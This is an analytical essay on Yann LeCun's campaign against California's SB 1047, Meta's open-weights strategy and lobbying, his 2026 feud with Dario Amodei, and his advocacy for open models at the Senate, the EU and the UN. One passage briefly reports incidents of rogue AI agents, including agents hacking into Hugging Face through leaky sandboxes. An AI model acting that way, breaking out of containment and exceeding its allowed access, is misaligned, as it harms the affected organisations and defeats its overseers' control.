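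The best survey evidence for LeCun's position came after the veto. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, polled 475 people, mostly academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. About 70% opposed halting research towards human-level AI until people could fully control it. This suggests that AI researchers oppose drastic restrictions, though SB 1047 would not have halted any research.

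Many researchers may have objected to SB 1047 itself and not to AI rules in general. Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reported on a letter from AI academics supporting a voluntary testing bill in California the following year. Milder proposals like it were winning over opponents of the previous year's "wider-ranging proposal", almost certainly SB 1047.

LeCun was therefore right that a good number of AI scientists shared his view of SB 1047. A majority of academic researchers may have shared it, since many of them need open models for their work. But he had no survey to support "overwhelming majority", and the available evidence points to a divided field. His claim would have been true if he had written "many AI scientists", as Bengio did of the other side.

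## Meta's open-weights strategy, its lobbying and LeCun's independence

LeCun signed the veto petition as a university professor, but he was also a senior employee of Meta, which opposed the bill and was the largest American developer of open-weight models. This raises the suspicion that he was defending his employer's business. Meta's reasons for giving Llama away, its lobbying reports, and what he and the company did after the veto provide a partial test of that suspicion.

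### Why Meta gave Llama away

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it, and somebody leaked the weights within about a week. Llama 2 followed in July and was free for most commercial uses. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote at the time that a more open ecosystem "would unlock more progress", according to Fortune (2024). CalMatters (2024) reported that people had downloaded Llama more than 300 million times by August 2024.

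Zuckerberg explained the strategy in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay he published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor for AI as it already depended on Apple and Google, whose software runs the phones most of its users have. He complained that Apple's fees and rules had kept Meta from building products it wanted to build. A strong, widely used open model, he thought, would prevent another company from owning the only good AI models and putting Meta in the same position again.

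He also expected Llama to become a shared standard, so that chip makers, cloud companies and programmers would adapt their work to it and Meta could use their improvements. Understanding AI quoted his claim that Meta had earlier "saved billions of dollars" by publishing the designs of its servers and data centres, because suppliers then standardised on them. If, hypothetically, Meta spent $1 billion a year running Llama and outside programmers found a way to run it 10% more cheaply, Meta would save $100 million a year. That is more than the computing to train Llama 3.1 405B would have cost, which was about $38 million at Lee's price.

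Meta could also afford to give its models away because it makes almost all its money from advertising, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic would have been giving away their product. Free models held down the prices those companies could charge, which suited Meta whether or not Zuckerberg intended it. Llama's licence also protected Meta's interests by requiring any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released to ask Meta for permission to use it. Most companies of that size were Meta's rivals.

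Zuckerberg also argued that open models would spread the benefits of AI and keep a few companies from holding all the power. He may have meant it, but his commercial reasons would hold only while Meta did not want to sell models itself and could afford to give them away. In the week of the essay, Lee suggested that training might one day become too expensive for even Zuckerberg to give models away.

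SB 1047 therefore threatened the open-weight strategy that Meta valued. By Zuckerberg's account, losing that strategy could have left Meta dependent on its competitors. LeCun wrote that "Meta will be fine", and an advertising company of its size would certainly have survived the bill.

### Rob Sherman's letter to Wiener

In June 2024 Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president and its deputy chief privacy officer for policy, sent Wiener a five-page letter about the bill. Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* described it as the first time Meta had publicly attacked AI regulation at the state level. The points that the Examiner and CalMatters reported can be set beside LeCun's nearest claims:

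| Sherman's point | LeCun's nearest claim | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Meta shares the goal of developing the most capable models safely | Supporters had a "distorted view" of AI | LeCun saw little danger to guard against |
| The bill requires companies to meet "standards that don't exist" | None | Only Sherman argued this |
| It puts "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and discourages releases like Llama | It would "essentially kill open source AI" | Same worry, far stronger wording |
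| It discourages "a key avenue for small businesses and startups to compete" | Start-ups "will just die" | Same worry, far stronger wording |
| It would "deter AI innovation in California" | It might "spell the end of the Californian technology industry" | Same worry, far stronger wording |

Sherman gave some of the reasoning that LeCun's posts lacked. According to CalMatters, Meta argued that developers would be less likely to release their models for fear of being held responsible for all the ways other people might use them. This exaggerated the bill's scope, which was limited to critical harms, but Lee and the Assembly committee also took seriously the fear of liability for other people's modifications.

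Sherman's most distinctive complaint was that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety tests in the bill, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use. Nobody had agreed on a standard, but the bill did not depend on an official benchmark because it let each developer write its own testing plan. Meta had also promised the White House in 2023 that it would test its models for dangerous abilities. When it released Llama 3.1 a few weeks after Sherman's letter, it published tests of whether the model helped volunteers carry out cyberattacks or plan chemical and biological attacks better than they could with a web search. Meta could therefore run such tests, but it could not know whether a court would later accept them as good enough, which is a fair worry about a law with penalties.

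Wiener answered, "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing." Both statements were accurate, at least for the great majority of start-ups, but Sherman had argued that the bill would discourage open releases, not ban them, and that start-ups would suffer as a result.

The overlap between Sherman's letter and LeCun's posts doesn't prove that Meta told him what to say, because Ng and the trade associations were making similar arguments. The dates are weak evidence too. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM had launched, first raised concerns about the bill in May, and LeCun's earliest recorded comment and Sherman's letter both came in June.

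The differences between LeCun's statements and Meta's are more revealing. Sherman took care to endorse Wiener's goals, as a company does when it hopes for amendments. LeCun had told TIME in January that the idea of AI threatening humanity's existence was "preposterous", and that summer he apparently called one of the bill's backers a cult master. A lobbyist trying to win concessions from Wiener would not have wanted that post, which suggests LeCun was not speaking for Meta.

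### What the lobbying reports show about SB 1047

Companies that lobby in California must report every quarter how much they paid and which bills they lobbied on, according to the California Secretary of State. They don't have to say how much went to each bill. Meta listed SB 1047 in each of its first three reports for 2024, among 29, 34 and 30 bills respectively. The reports appear in California Target Book's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act*, a page about another bill that Meta lobbied on.

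Meta spent nearly $366,000 on lobbying in the third quarter, which covered the August amendments, the final votes and the veto, according to LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials*. SB 1047's share could have been almost nothing or most of the total. An even split across the bills Meta lobbied on would put it at about $12,000, but there is no reason to think Meta split the money evenly. Some of the other bills would have made it pay news publishers or change how its apps treat children, and those could have affected its profits sooner.

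Even the whole sum was small for Meta. In the same quarter, Amazon reported more than $918,000 and Google almost $11 million, most of Google's related to the fight over payments for news. Axios (2025) calculated from Meta's disclosures that the company spent $24.2 million on federal lobbying in 2024.

Trade groups did some of the lobbying. Meta belongs to the Chamber of Progress and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which both listed SB 1047 in their reports for the same three quarters. It also belongs to TechNet, an industry association active in Sacramento. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked Newsom for a veto on 6 September, complaining of "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". The final bill did not impose liability regardless of culpability, because the state had to prove that a developer had broken a duty. Members pay these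 groups for work on many issues, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of Meta's money the groups spent opposing SB 1047.

The lobbying reports also leave out much of what companies do outside the legislature. According to LAist, Wiener said that Google's effort against his bill was "not a tidal wave of activity" in the Capitol and was "much more online and on social media". LeCun's posts belong in the same category. They reached a very large audience, but lobbying reports don't cover opinions that a scientist posts online.

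### Meta's spending on state politics after the veto

Meta began spending far more on California politics the year after the veto. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) put its total for 2025 at nearly $30 million. The main items were these:

| Meta's spending in California in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Its own political committee, founded to support candidates who favour fewer AI regulations | $20 million |
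| California Leads, a committee it funded together with Google and a venture capital firm | $5 million |
| Lobbying state officials | At least $4.6 million |
| Donations to non-profits at the request of state officials | $1,245,000 |

The lobbying figure was by far Meta's highest since it started lobbying the state in 2010. Meta made the donations in 34 payments, at the request of officials including Newsom. His spokesman said that such gifts do not influence the governor's decisions. The donations were probably in addition to the $30 million, since the other three items nearly add up to that total.

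Meta was interested above all in who would succeed Newsom, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Invest Millions In Pro-AI Silicon Valley Super PAC*. Its California committee is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Meta had put $65 million into two super PACs, according to a Politico report cited in Ben's Bites' *Meta gives $65M to two super PACs to elect California state candidates*. Of that, $45 million went to the committee that also works in other states. The $65 million is less than three hours of Meta's 2025 revenue, which CalMatters gives as $201 billion.

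Meta promises on its website that it expects nothing in return for its campaign contributions. That may be literally true, but the committee exists to elect legislators who already agree with Meta, so the company doesn't need favours from them.

This money can't have affected SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed, but it shows how much Meta cares about keeping state AI laws light. The committee's stated purpose was fewer AI regulations in general, with no special mention of open weights.

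### Meta's turn to closed models and its partial return

In July 2025, the same month Meta moved $20 million to its California committee, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" as AI approached superintelligence. This was a marked change from his essay the year before. In April 2026, Meta released a new flagship model, Muse Spark, without its weights.

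Meta partly returned to open models in August, when it released Muse Glimmer, a family of open models small enough to run on a laptop, with a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*). Zuckerberg wanted American open models to be the best in the world and urged the removal of "hurdles" that made it harder for them to compete. He also warned against letting a few companies control superintelligence (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI, replied that nobody could control something so much smarter than people. Aguirre wanted governments to pause advanced AI development, so the choice between open and closed models was secondary for him.

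A laptop model is far smaller than anything SB 1047 covered. A good laptop can hold roughly 30 billion weights. If Meta trained a model of that size on 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as it used for Llama 3.1 405B, the usual formula would give:

6 × 30 billion × 30 trillion = 5.4×10^24 operations

This is about 5% of the bill's threshold. Meta was therefore openly releasing the kind of model that the bill would not have covered, and withholding its flagship even though the bill had never become law. Sherman and LeCun had feared that liability would end the release of large Llama models, but Meta made that decision for its own reasons.

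Meta kept opposing AI regulation throughout these changes, even as its openness varied. Zuckerberg's commercial arguments of 2024 explain this better than his public-spirited ones, because a company that gives away models to gain an advantage over its rivals will stop when the advantage disappears.

### Whether LeCun spoke for Meta

LeCun supported openness before Meta released Llama and continued to support it after Meta lost interest, which suggests that he was not simply repeating his employer's position.

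LeCun was sharing his work long before he joined Facebook in December 2013. He and two colleagues had put online, for anyone to use, MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which many students have trained their first model. Earlier in 2013 he and Bengio had founded a machine-learning conference whose papers and reviews anyone can read. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. LeCun joked on Twitter that every new baby might also grow up to spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. He was working for Facebook by then, but the first Llama was still four years away.

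This history shows that LeCun was sincere about openness, but it doesn't lead automatically to his position on SB 1047. Bengio, who founded the same conference and had much the same habits, endorsed the bill. The two scientists disagreed about whether to share a model that might break into computers, which is very different from sharing pictures of digits.

LeCun was also willing to contradict Meta. In May 2024, shortly before he began posting about the bill, he publicly advised students not to work on large language models, the technology on which Meta was spending billions. But his low opinion of these models suited Meta in one respect, because it is easier to defend giving away a model that isn't very capable.

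Meta may instead have taken its position from LeCun. He was its best-known scientist and founded the research laboratory that created PyTorch, a programming tool that Meta gave away and that became a standard in the field. Zuckerberg cited PyTorch as one of his precedents in 2024. But he also cited the server designs, which Facebook began publishing in 2011, and React, a tool for building websites that it released in May 2013, both before LeCun arrived. LeCun was still at Meta when Zuckerberg grew more cautious about open releases in July 2025. He may have helped to persuade the company, but he could not hold it to his view once its interests changed.

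The order of events best fits a sincere conviction that happened to match Meta's interests for a few years. LeCun's job still mattered, because Meta had no reason to discourage his posts, whereas a chief scientist at OpenAI with the same opinions might have been asked to keep quiet. The public therefore hears most from scientists whose beliefs suit their employers, even if every one of them is honest. LeCun was entitled to sign the petition as a professor, but he could have been more open with Newsom's office by listing his Meta affiliation too.

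LeCun's views on openness did not change after he left Meta in late 2025. In June 2026 he attacked the US government for blocking foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos 5. Kitson (2026) reported in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* that he compared this to banning the printing press, a medieval way of keeping people stupid. Both models were closed and belonged to a company he dislikes. Meta was no longer paying him and had nothing obvious to gain from his defending foreigners' right to use them.

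This is good evidence of independence, but LeCun never had to choose between his principle and an employer that was campaigning against it. Meta never publicly turned against open weights, and in July 2026 it signed a letter with Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies urging Washington not to restrict them, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). After years of arguing for open weights in public, LeCun also had his reputation to consider, whether or not Meta was paying him.

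### LeCun's interest in AMI Labs

In May 2026, when discussing predictions that AI would wipe out large numbers of office jobs, LeCun said, "Don't listen to CEOs," because they "have a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell" (Fortune, 2026). He recommended listening to economists instead.

The rule applies to LeCun too. He chairs AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in early 2026 to build world models as an alternative to large language models. At the VivaTech trade fair in Paris that June, he called people who expect language models to lead to superintelligence "LLM pilled" and "hypnotized", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He said there was "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through such models and that AMI Labs was about "leapfrogging" them. This may be good science, but it is also what a founder in his position would tell investors,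 because AMI Labs will be harder to fund if language models keep improving quickly.

LeCun has a weaker stake in open weights than in the claim that language models are limited. AMI Labs doesn't depend on giving away language models and would probably survive a law that restricted them, though like any developer it would prefer no rules on model development at all. His interests are therefore a reason to discount his claims about the limits of language models more heavily than his claims about openness. They aren't a reason to dismiss either entirely, since he was already disparaging language models while he worked at Meta, which made them.

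LeCun's rule is also too narrow, because it applies only to people who exaggerate what AI can do. In 2024, Meta had an interest in playing down the danger of models it wanted to release. By the same reasoning, Californians had reason to be wary when Meta's chief AI scientist told them there was little to fear.

In an October 2026 interview, LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about a string of incidents with rogue AI agents, including the one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face. He said the agents had done what people asked, but the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed poor human oversight.

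He may be right, but if he is, a developer's carelessness caused the damage. The usual answer to a preventable accident is to require the people who can prevent it to take care, and SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care.

### The 2026 dispute with Dario Amodei

LeCun was already attacking Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, while still at Meta. The Decoder reported a post in which LeCun called Amodei a "doomer" who nevertheless "keeps working on 'AGI'", meaning AI as capable as people. LeCun suggested that Amodei was either dishonest or had a "huge superiority complex" and believed only he was enlightened enough to be trusted with AI.

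The argument grew in the summer of 2026, when the Chinese open model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the price. Anthropic did not sign the industry letter defending open weights, and others in the industry accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied in late July, writing that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*).

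LeCun did not accept this. On 22 November, days after Anthropic's shares began trading, he shared a video of Amodei testifying to Congress and wrote that Amodei had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal". LeCun said Amodei did this to stay in control. He called it a new form of medieval obscurantism and repeated his printing-press comparison, this time likening Anthropic to the Ottoman Empire. He added that Amodei had left OpenAI because he would not have control there, and that effective altruism, which he called a "messianic cult", "basically owns Anthropic". *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the post had nearly a million views by the next morning. Amodei had not answered it by 25 November, so his July statement remained Anthropic's reply.

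The video was more than three years old. It came from a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023, according to *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 观察者网. Amodei testified a week after Meta released Llama 2. He told the senators that a company can no longer monitor or control a model after releasing it openly. That accurately describes open weights, and LeCun would hardly dispute it. But he disagrees with Amodei's warning that uncontrolled releases could lead to "a very dangerous place".

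LeCun says the exaggeration began with GPT-2, and he has a good case about that model. Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research when it held back the full version in February 2019. New Scientist called the fears overblown the next day. Later that year, researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found the model's text. A version about half the size of the full one scored 6.72 out of 10, and the full one scored 6.91. The scores were so close that withholding the full version protected nobody once OpenAI had released the smaller one in August. But they also show that people found the text fairly convincing, so the worry about fake news was not absurd. A false alarm in 2019 is also weak evidence about the risks of current models, which can break into a web browser.

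The charge that Amodei wants open models made illegal is harder to support. Anthropic asks for three things, none of which is a ban on open weights: keeping powerful chips away from authoritarian governments, stopping companies from copying models on an industrial scale by training on their outputs, and compulsory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. During the fight over SB 1047, Anthropic also asked for changes that made the bill easier on open-weight developers.

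But Amodei's denial is narrower than it sounds. He praised open models that lack dangerous capabilities, and compulsory testing would presumably have consequences for models that fail. If the most capable open models failed, the rule would keep their weights off the internet, while the developer of an equally capable closed model could add filters and keep selling it. The other two measures would mainly affect Chinese companies, which make most of the best open models. Anthropic would gain customers from all three measures. LeCun's description of the policy is wrong, but he has reason to think it would hurt open developers more than Anthropic.

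LeCun's account of Amodei's motives is weaker, and he keeps changing it. In October he told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded" and "crazy", which implies that Amodei believes his own warnings. Seven weeks later he described the same warnings as a plan to stay in power. He also told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", although in May he had accused chief executives of talking up AI's power to help sell it. Amodei could be both sincere and self-interested, since people sometimes persuade themselves of things that benefit them, but LeCun offered no evidence either way. He pointed to Amodei's family ties to effective altruism, through a sister married to a founder of one of its main philanthropies, but those ties would explain a sincere fear of AI at least as well as a pretended one.

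LeCun defended openness before Meta had Llama models to protect, which is a good reason to believe that he means it. The same reasoning applies to Amodei's warnings about open releases. By LeCun's own account, Amodei has been giving them since GPT-2 in early 2019, when Anthropic did not exist and OpenAI was not yet selling access to its models.

Even a correct account of Amodei's motives would not answer his main argument. He wrote in July that capable models might let attackers quickly turn widely available materials into pandemic viruses, while a defence would take years to organise even in the best case. He wanted developers to test their models for this ability before release. LeCun's reported remarks in November were about who would control AI and did not address viruses.

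## LeCun's case for open weights in international AI governance

From 2023 to 2025, before his 2026 quarrel with Amodei, LeCun argued for open weights before the US Senate, European policymakers and the United Nations. He relied there on an argument he hardly used in California. He expected people to get most of their information from AI assistants soon, and he thought a few American or Chinese companies should not control those assistants. He therefore argued that every country would need open models it could adapt to its own languages and culture.

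### The Senate testimony of September 2023

LeCun first set out this case in full on 19 September 2023, before the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (transcript in *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Senator Jon Ossoff, unsure what LeCun wanted, asked whether Congress should require developers to open their models. LeCun said no and asked only that Congress not regulate open models "out of existence".

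He then described a future, perhaps a decade or two away, in which an AI assistant handles everything a person does online. Such systems would hold all human knowledge. "That cannot be proprietary; it's too dangerous," he said. They would have to know every language and culture. He thought no private company could manage that alone, so a very wide public would have to contribute, as people do to Wikipedia.

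This went further than his opening statement, in which he accepted a role for proprietary models and said that not every model should be open. He reconciled the two by distinguishing the basic model, which he thought should be open, from the products that companies build on it. But much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business is selling access to their own basic models, which by his distinction should be open.

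LeCun also appealed to the national interest. He wrote in his prepared testimony that sharing current tools would let Americans improve AI faster than potential adversaries could build on it, and that the leading models would then "represent and share our values". He welcomed work with regulators on transparency, safety testing and common international standards, a much friendlier tone than he took towards Wiener's bill the next year.

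The committee's chairman, Mark Warner, remained concerned. He had opened the hearing by warning that released weights help foreign governments as much as they help start-ups. LeCun's talk of "democratizing" access reminded him of the early social media companies, which had promised to work out the guardrails later but, in his view, never did.

LeCun praised an argument by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, that America's strength lies in spreading inventions through its economy. Ding replied that he agreed openness helps with that, but was "less convinced" that it was the best way to reduce the harm from powerful models. He preferred OpenAI's approach of keeping the model on its own servers, where the company could set rules for its use and shut out Chinese developers.

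Senator James Lankford then asked about Meta's partnership with the Chinese company Alibaba, since LeCun had just said that Meta did not operate in China. LeCun answered that Alibaba had installed Llama 2 and was offering it to cloud customers outside China. He did not say what Alibaba might do with the model inside China, which Meta could not control. Lankford also pointed out that developers in the United Arab Emirates had released their own open model, which no American law could reach. That point supports LeCun's case, because a rule in one country does not restrict releases in others.

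### The accusation of regulatory capture

On 29 October 2023, LeCun accused Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of trying to capture their regulators. He was answering Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns about the dangers of AI. According to DailyAI, LeCun said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted open AI research outlawed. He warned that if regulation wiped out open-source AI, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control "people's entire digital diet".

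The forum thread *Regulate Us!* has a longer text of the post, in which LeCun called Tegmark, Hinton, Bengio and Russell "singular-but-vocal exceptions" among academics. That doesn't fit the large survey from the same autumn, in which over a third of AI researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. His claim that most academics favoured open research was more plausible, though academics can favour open research without wanting every model released. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he said it was "incredibly arrogant" of companies to think that only they could develop AI safely.

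Hassabis told CNBC two days later that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments, and that people should discuss the risks of more capable systems before those systems arrived. Hinton answered a similar charge from Ng by pointing out that he had left Google to speak freely. LeCun had a stronger case against Altman, who had asked the Senate in May 2023 to consider licences for the most capable models. But that same month OpenAI proposed exempting open-source projects below a high capability threshold from such rules, a position that is hard to describe as a ban on open research.

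Later events support part of the charge. By July 2026, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had all published proposals for regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that their companies already had the lawyers and security staff to handle a complex certification process, which would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers. That could entrench the three companies even if the men are sincere. These events don't show that they planned this in 2023, and OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047 when they could have backed actual legislation.

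### The Mozilla statement and Bletchley Park

Two days after that post, and one day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Mozilla published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which LeCun had signed. The statement, which eventually had more than 1,800 signatories, called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight, proprietary control could protect society. It asked governments to support independent research, public scrutiny and new competitors.

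The letter was milder than LeCun's own posts. Its signatories accepted that open models carry risks and said they disagreed among themselves about how developers should release them. They warned against rushing into "the wrong kind of regulation" but named no specific regulation, so a supporter of SB 1047 could have signed the letter without contradiction.

At the summit, on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They neither called for limits on open weights nor endorsed openness. They also backed an international scientific report on the risks and chose Bengio, one of the people LeCun had just accused of fearmongering, to lead it. Meta and other companies agreed there to work with governments on testing new models before release.

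### The EU AI Act and the French commission

At the Senate hearing, Mike Rounds asked LeCun about the European Union's AI Act, which was then under negotiation. LeCun said that some of its principles were "probably a good idea" but that European start-ups and industry opposed the details. He added that his knowledge was "too superficial" for him to say more.

The dispute that mattered most to open-weight developers came two months later, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build applications, should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The proposal was consistent with LeCun's principle of regulating applications, but other people who agreed with him were much closer to the negotiations. Jean-Noël Barrot, then France's digital minister, signed the Mozilla letter alongside LeCun, as did Arthur Mensch and Cédric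 O of Mistral. O had himself been digital minister until 2022. The signatures show that these men agreed with LeCun about openness, but not who had persuaded whom.

On 5 December, the day before the final round of EU negotiations began, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance with about 50 companies, universities and other organisations to promote open AI. The timing helped the companies' message, but France and Mistral had taken their positions weeks earlier. The negotiators kept binding rules for general-purpose models, which LeCun had opposed, but partially exempted models with open weights.

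In September 2023 the French government appointed LeCun to a commission of about 15 members to advise it on AI. Anne Bouverot, who also signed the Mozilla letter, chaired it with the economist Philippe Aghion, and both Mensch and O were members. In March 2024 the commission gave President Emmanuel Macron 25 recommendations, including public investment of about €5 billion a year for five years, so that France would not have to rely on AI from elsewhere. LeCun shared responsibility for the report, but several other members already held similar views, and the commission might well have reached the same conclusions without him.

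### The UN Security Council

On 19 December 2024, less than three months after Newsom's veto, LeCun briefed the UN Security Council. The United States held the Council's presidency and had made the meeting one of its "signature events", according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The other outside expert was Fei-Fei Li, who had also opposed SB 1047.

The official record, the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), shows that LeCun asked for more than he had in Washington. He wanted countries to collect their cultural material, put supercomputers in several regions and jointly train a "free and open universal foundation model". He also wanted them to unify their regulations so that nothing would hinder open models. As evidence that the approach worked, he said people had downloaded Llama 650 million times and published 85,000 models derived from it.

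LeCun told the Council that current AI posed no significantly greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He accepted that foundation models "must go through rigorous testing and red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. SB 1047 would have required a form of that testing for the largest models. LeCun did not say who should require testing or what should happen to a model that failed.

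All 15 members of the Council spoke. None mentioned open-source models, but several shared LeCun's concern about dependence. Algeria's representative said that the gap between rich and poor countries in AI was about "sovereignty itself", and China's representative objected to a handful of countries making the rules. France's representative announced that the coming Paris summit would examine the concentration of the AI market. They mostly wanted governments to have a greater say, through the UN or new international rules, whereas LeCun wanted governments not to obstruct open models.

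Russia's ambassador came closest to LeCun's language, saying that AI should be "understandable, open and unbiased" and should respect each civilisation's history, identity and traditions. Because his government censors its press, the statement points to a weakness in the argument from culture. A state can fine-tune an open model to repeat its propaganda and call the result cultural diversity. LeCun could answer that the state's critics can download the same weights and build a rival assistant, which they couldn't do if the state had banned foreign services instead. However, a rival assistant helps only where people can use it safely.

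The Council adopted no text at the meeting. When it debated AI again in September 2025, its members still disagreed about whether to centralise the rules or leave them to each country, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

### Paris, three weeks after DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public model at the time. LeCun wrote that this showed open models overtaking proprietary ones, rather than China overtaking America. He noted that DeepSeek had benefited from open research, including Meta's PyTorch and Llama.

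Other countries now had a strong open model from outside the United States, which helped LeCun's case abroad but weakened the one he had made to the Senate. He had told American legislators that openness would keep the United States ahead of its adversaries, yet by his own account a Chinese company had used American openness to catch up. His arguments for American leadership and for other countries' independence had always been in tension, because the more a model carries American values abroad, the less it frees other countries from American influence.

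That February, LeCun repeated his proposal for joint training at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which Bouverot, his colleague from the French commission, organised for Macron. In the news story *Meta’s Yann LeCun*, he describes data centres around the world that keep their own data confidential but "contribute to a common model".

About 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed the closing statement, which called for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" and for markets not to become concentrated. "Open" here does not necessarily mean open weights. France and its partners also launched Current AI, a public-interest AI foundation, with an initial $400 million. The United States refused to sign the statement, although Vice-President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation in his speech, much as LeCun might have done. Britain didn't sign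 either.

### What he can be shown to have influenced

In a speech at UN headquarters on 23 June 2026, LeCun said that his message to the Security Council "didn't go very far". He said he had also tried to persuade Meta's leaders to take a large part in joint training, but "that didn't quite fly". *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) includes an unofficial transcript of the speech.

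| Decision | How it compared with LeCun's wishes | Evidence that he influenced it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | No limits on open weights, but a warning of catastrophe | None |
| EU AI Act agreement, December 2023 | Some relief for open models, but rules on model development | Public arguments only |
| French commission's report, March 2024 | Large investment in French AI | He was a member |
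| Security Council meeting, December 2024 | No decision | None |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | "Open" AI and less concentration, in general terms | Shared colleagues, but no sign that he shaped the text |

Others made the same case, sometimes before LeCun did. In June 2023, three months before LeCun's Senate testimony, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told a House committee that open-source AI was "extremely aligned" with American interests, according to VentureBeat. LeCun's fame probably brought the argument to people Delangue could not have reached. But governments that wanted their own AI industries had reasons to like open models even without a Turing Award winner's recommendation.

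### The argument from language and culture

LeCun gave the fullest version of the argument in the June 2026 speech. He said that people increasingly get information through AI assistants instead of directly from primary sources, and that smart glasses will extend this to most of daily life. Every AI system is biased in some way, he argued, so if a few companies own the systems, their biases will shape languages, political opinions and values everywhere. Because most countries lack the money or the expertise to build a first-rate language model, he said, they should share an open one and fine-tune it, so that people can choose among many assistants, as they do among newspapers.

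It's hard to dispute that a few companies should not filter the world's information, but that only weakly supports a rule that the law must leave open models alone. Governments have other ways to limit a dominant company's influence, such as competition law or rules like those many countries have for broadcasters. A model that answers questions well in Wolof or Khmer does not obviously need to be good at attacking power networks. SB 1047 would have left Llama 3.1 alone, and any country could have kept adapting it.

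LeCun said people "will just use the best system that's around", so a shared model would have to outperform the proprietary ones. He said this for another reason, but if he is right, countries can't settle for an older, safer open model, because their citizens will ignore it and use ChatGPT. His argument therefore depends on opening the most capable models, whose release worries his opponents most. Someone who thinks a frontier model could help start a pandemic will not accept that risk to protect a language, so the argument from culture doesn't avoid the argument about danger.

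LeCun briefly addressed the danger, saying that people had "very widely overstated" it. Richardson (2026) reports in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1* that, in a conversation after the speech, he added that language models were not yet smart and therefore not dangerous, and that having a recipe was not the same as building a weapon. His point about recipes is stronger for biological weapons than for hacking, where a model can carry out the attack itself.

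### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a model's weights are released, people in any country can copy them immediately and keep them permanently. If American officials decide that an open model is too dangerous, they can't recall the copies in Brazil or Iran, where people had no say in the release. In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military described adapting an early Llama model for intelligence work. Meta's licence forbade military use, but the company had no practical way to stop them. Warner had warned of this risk at the Senate hearing.

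But a country that wants independence values the fact that open weights cannot be recalled. In June 2026 the US government suddenly cut foreigners off from Anthropic's most advanced models, and Fortune (2026) described Europe reckoning with its dependence on American AI. LeCun told an audience in Paris that month, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no", according to Kitson. A hospital in Lyon that had built its records system on one of those models would have had to replace it at short notice, but a hospital running downloaded weights on its own machines would have been unaffected. If a foreign power cannot withdraw a model, however, its maker cannot recall it in an emergency either.

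The cut-off is the best evidence for LeCun's position in the international debate, because it showed that depending on closed foreign models was a practical risk. It supports having good open models available, but not a right to release any model regardless of its abilities. A government could protect itself from a cut-off by keeping a copy of a model that had passed safety tests.

### What a download leaves out

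An open model gives a country permanent use of one version, but the company that trained it still decides what goes into the next one and whether to release it. Meta, for example, withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU in 2024 and did not release the weights of Muse Spark in April 2026. Countries that had relied on Llama could keep using the versions they had, but those would become outdated.

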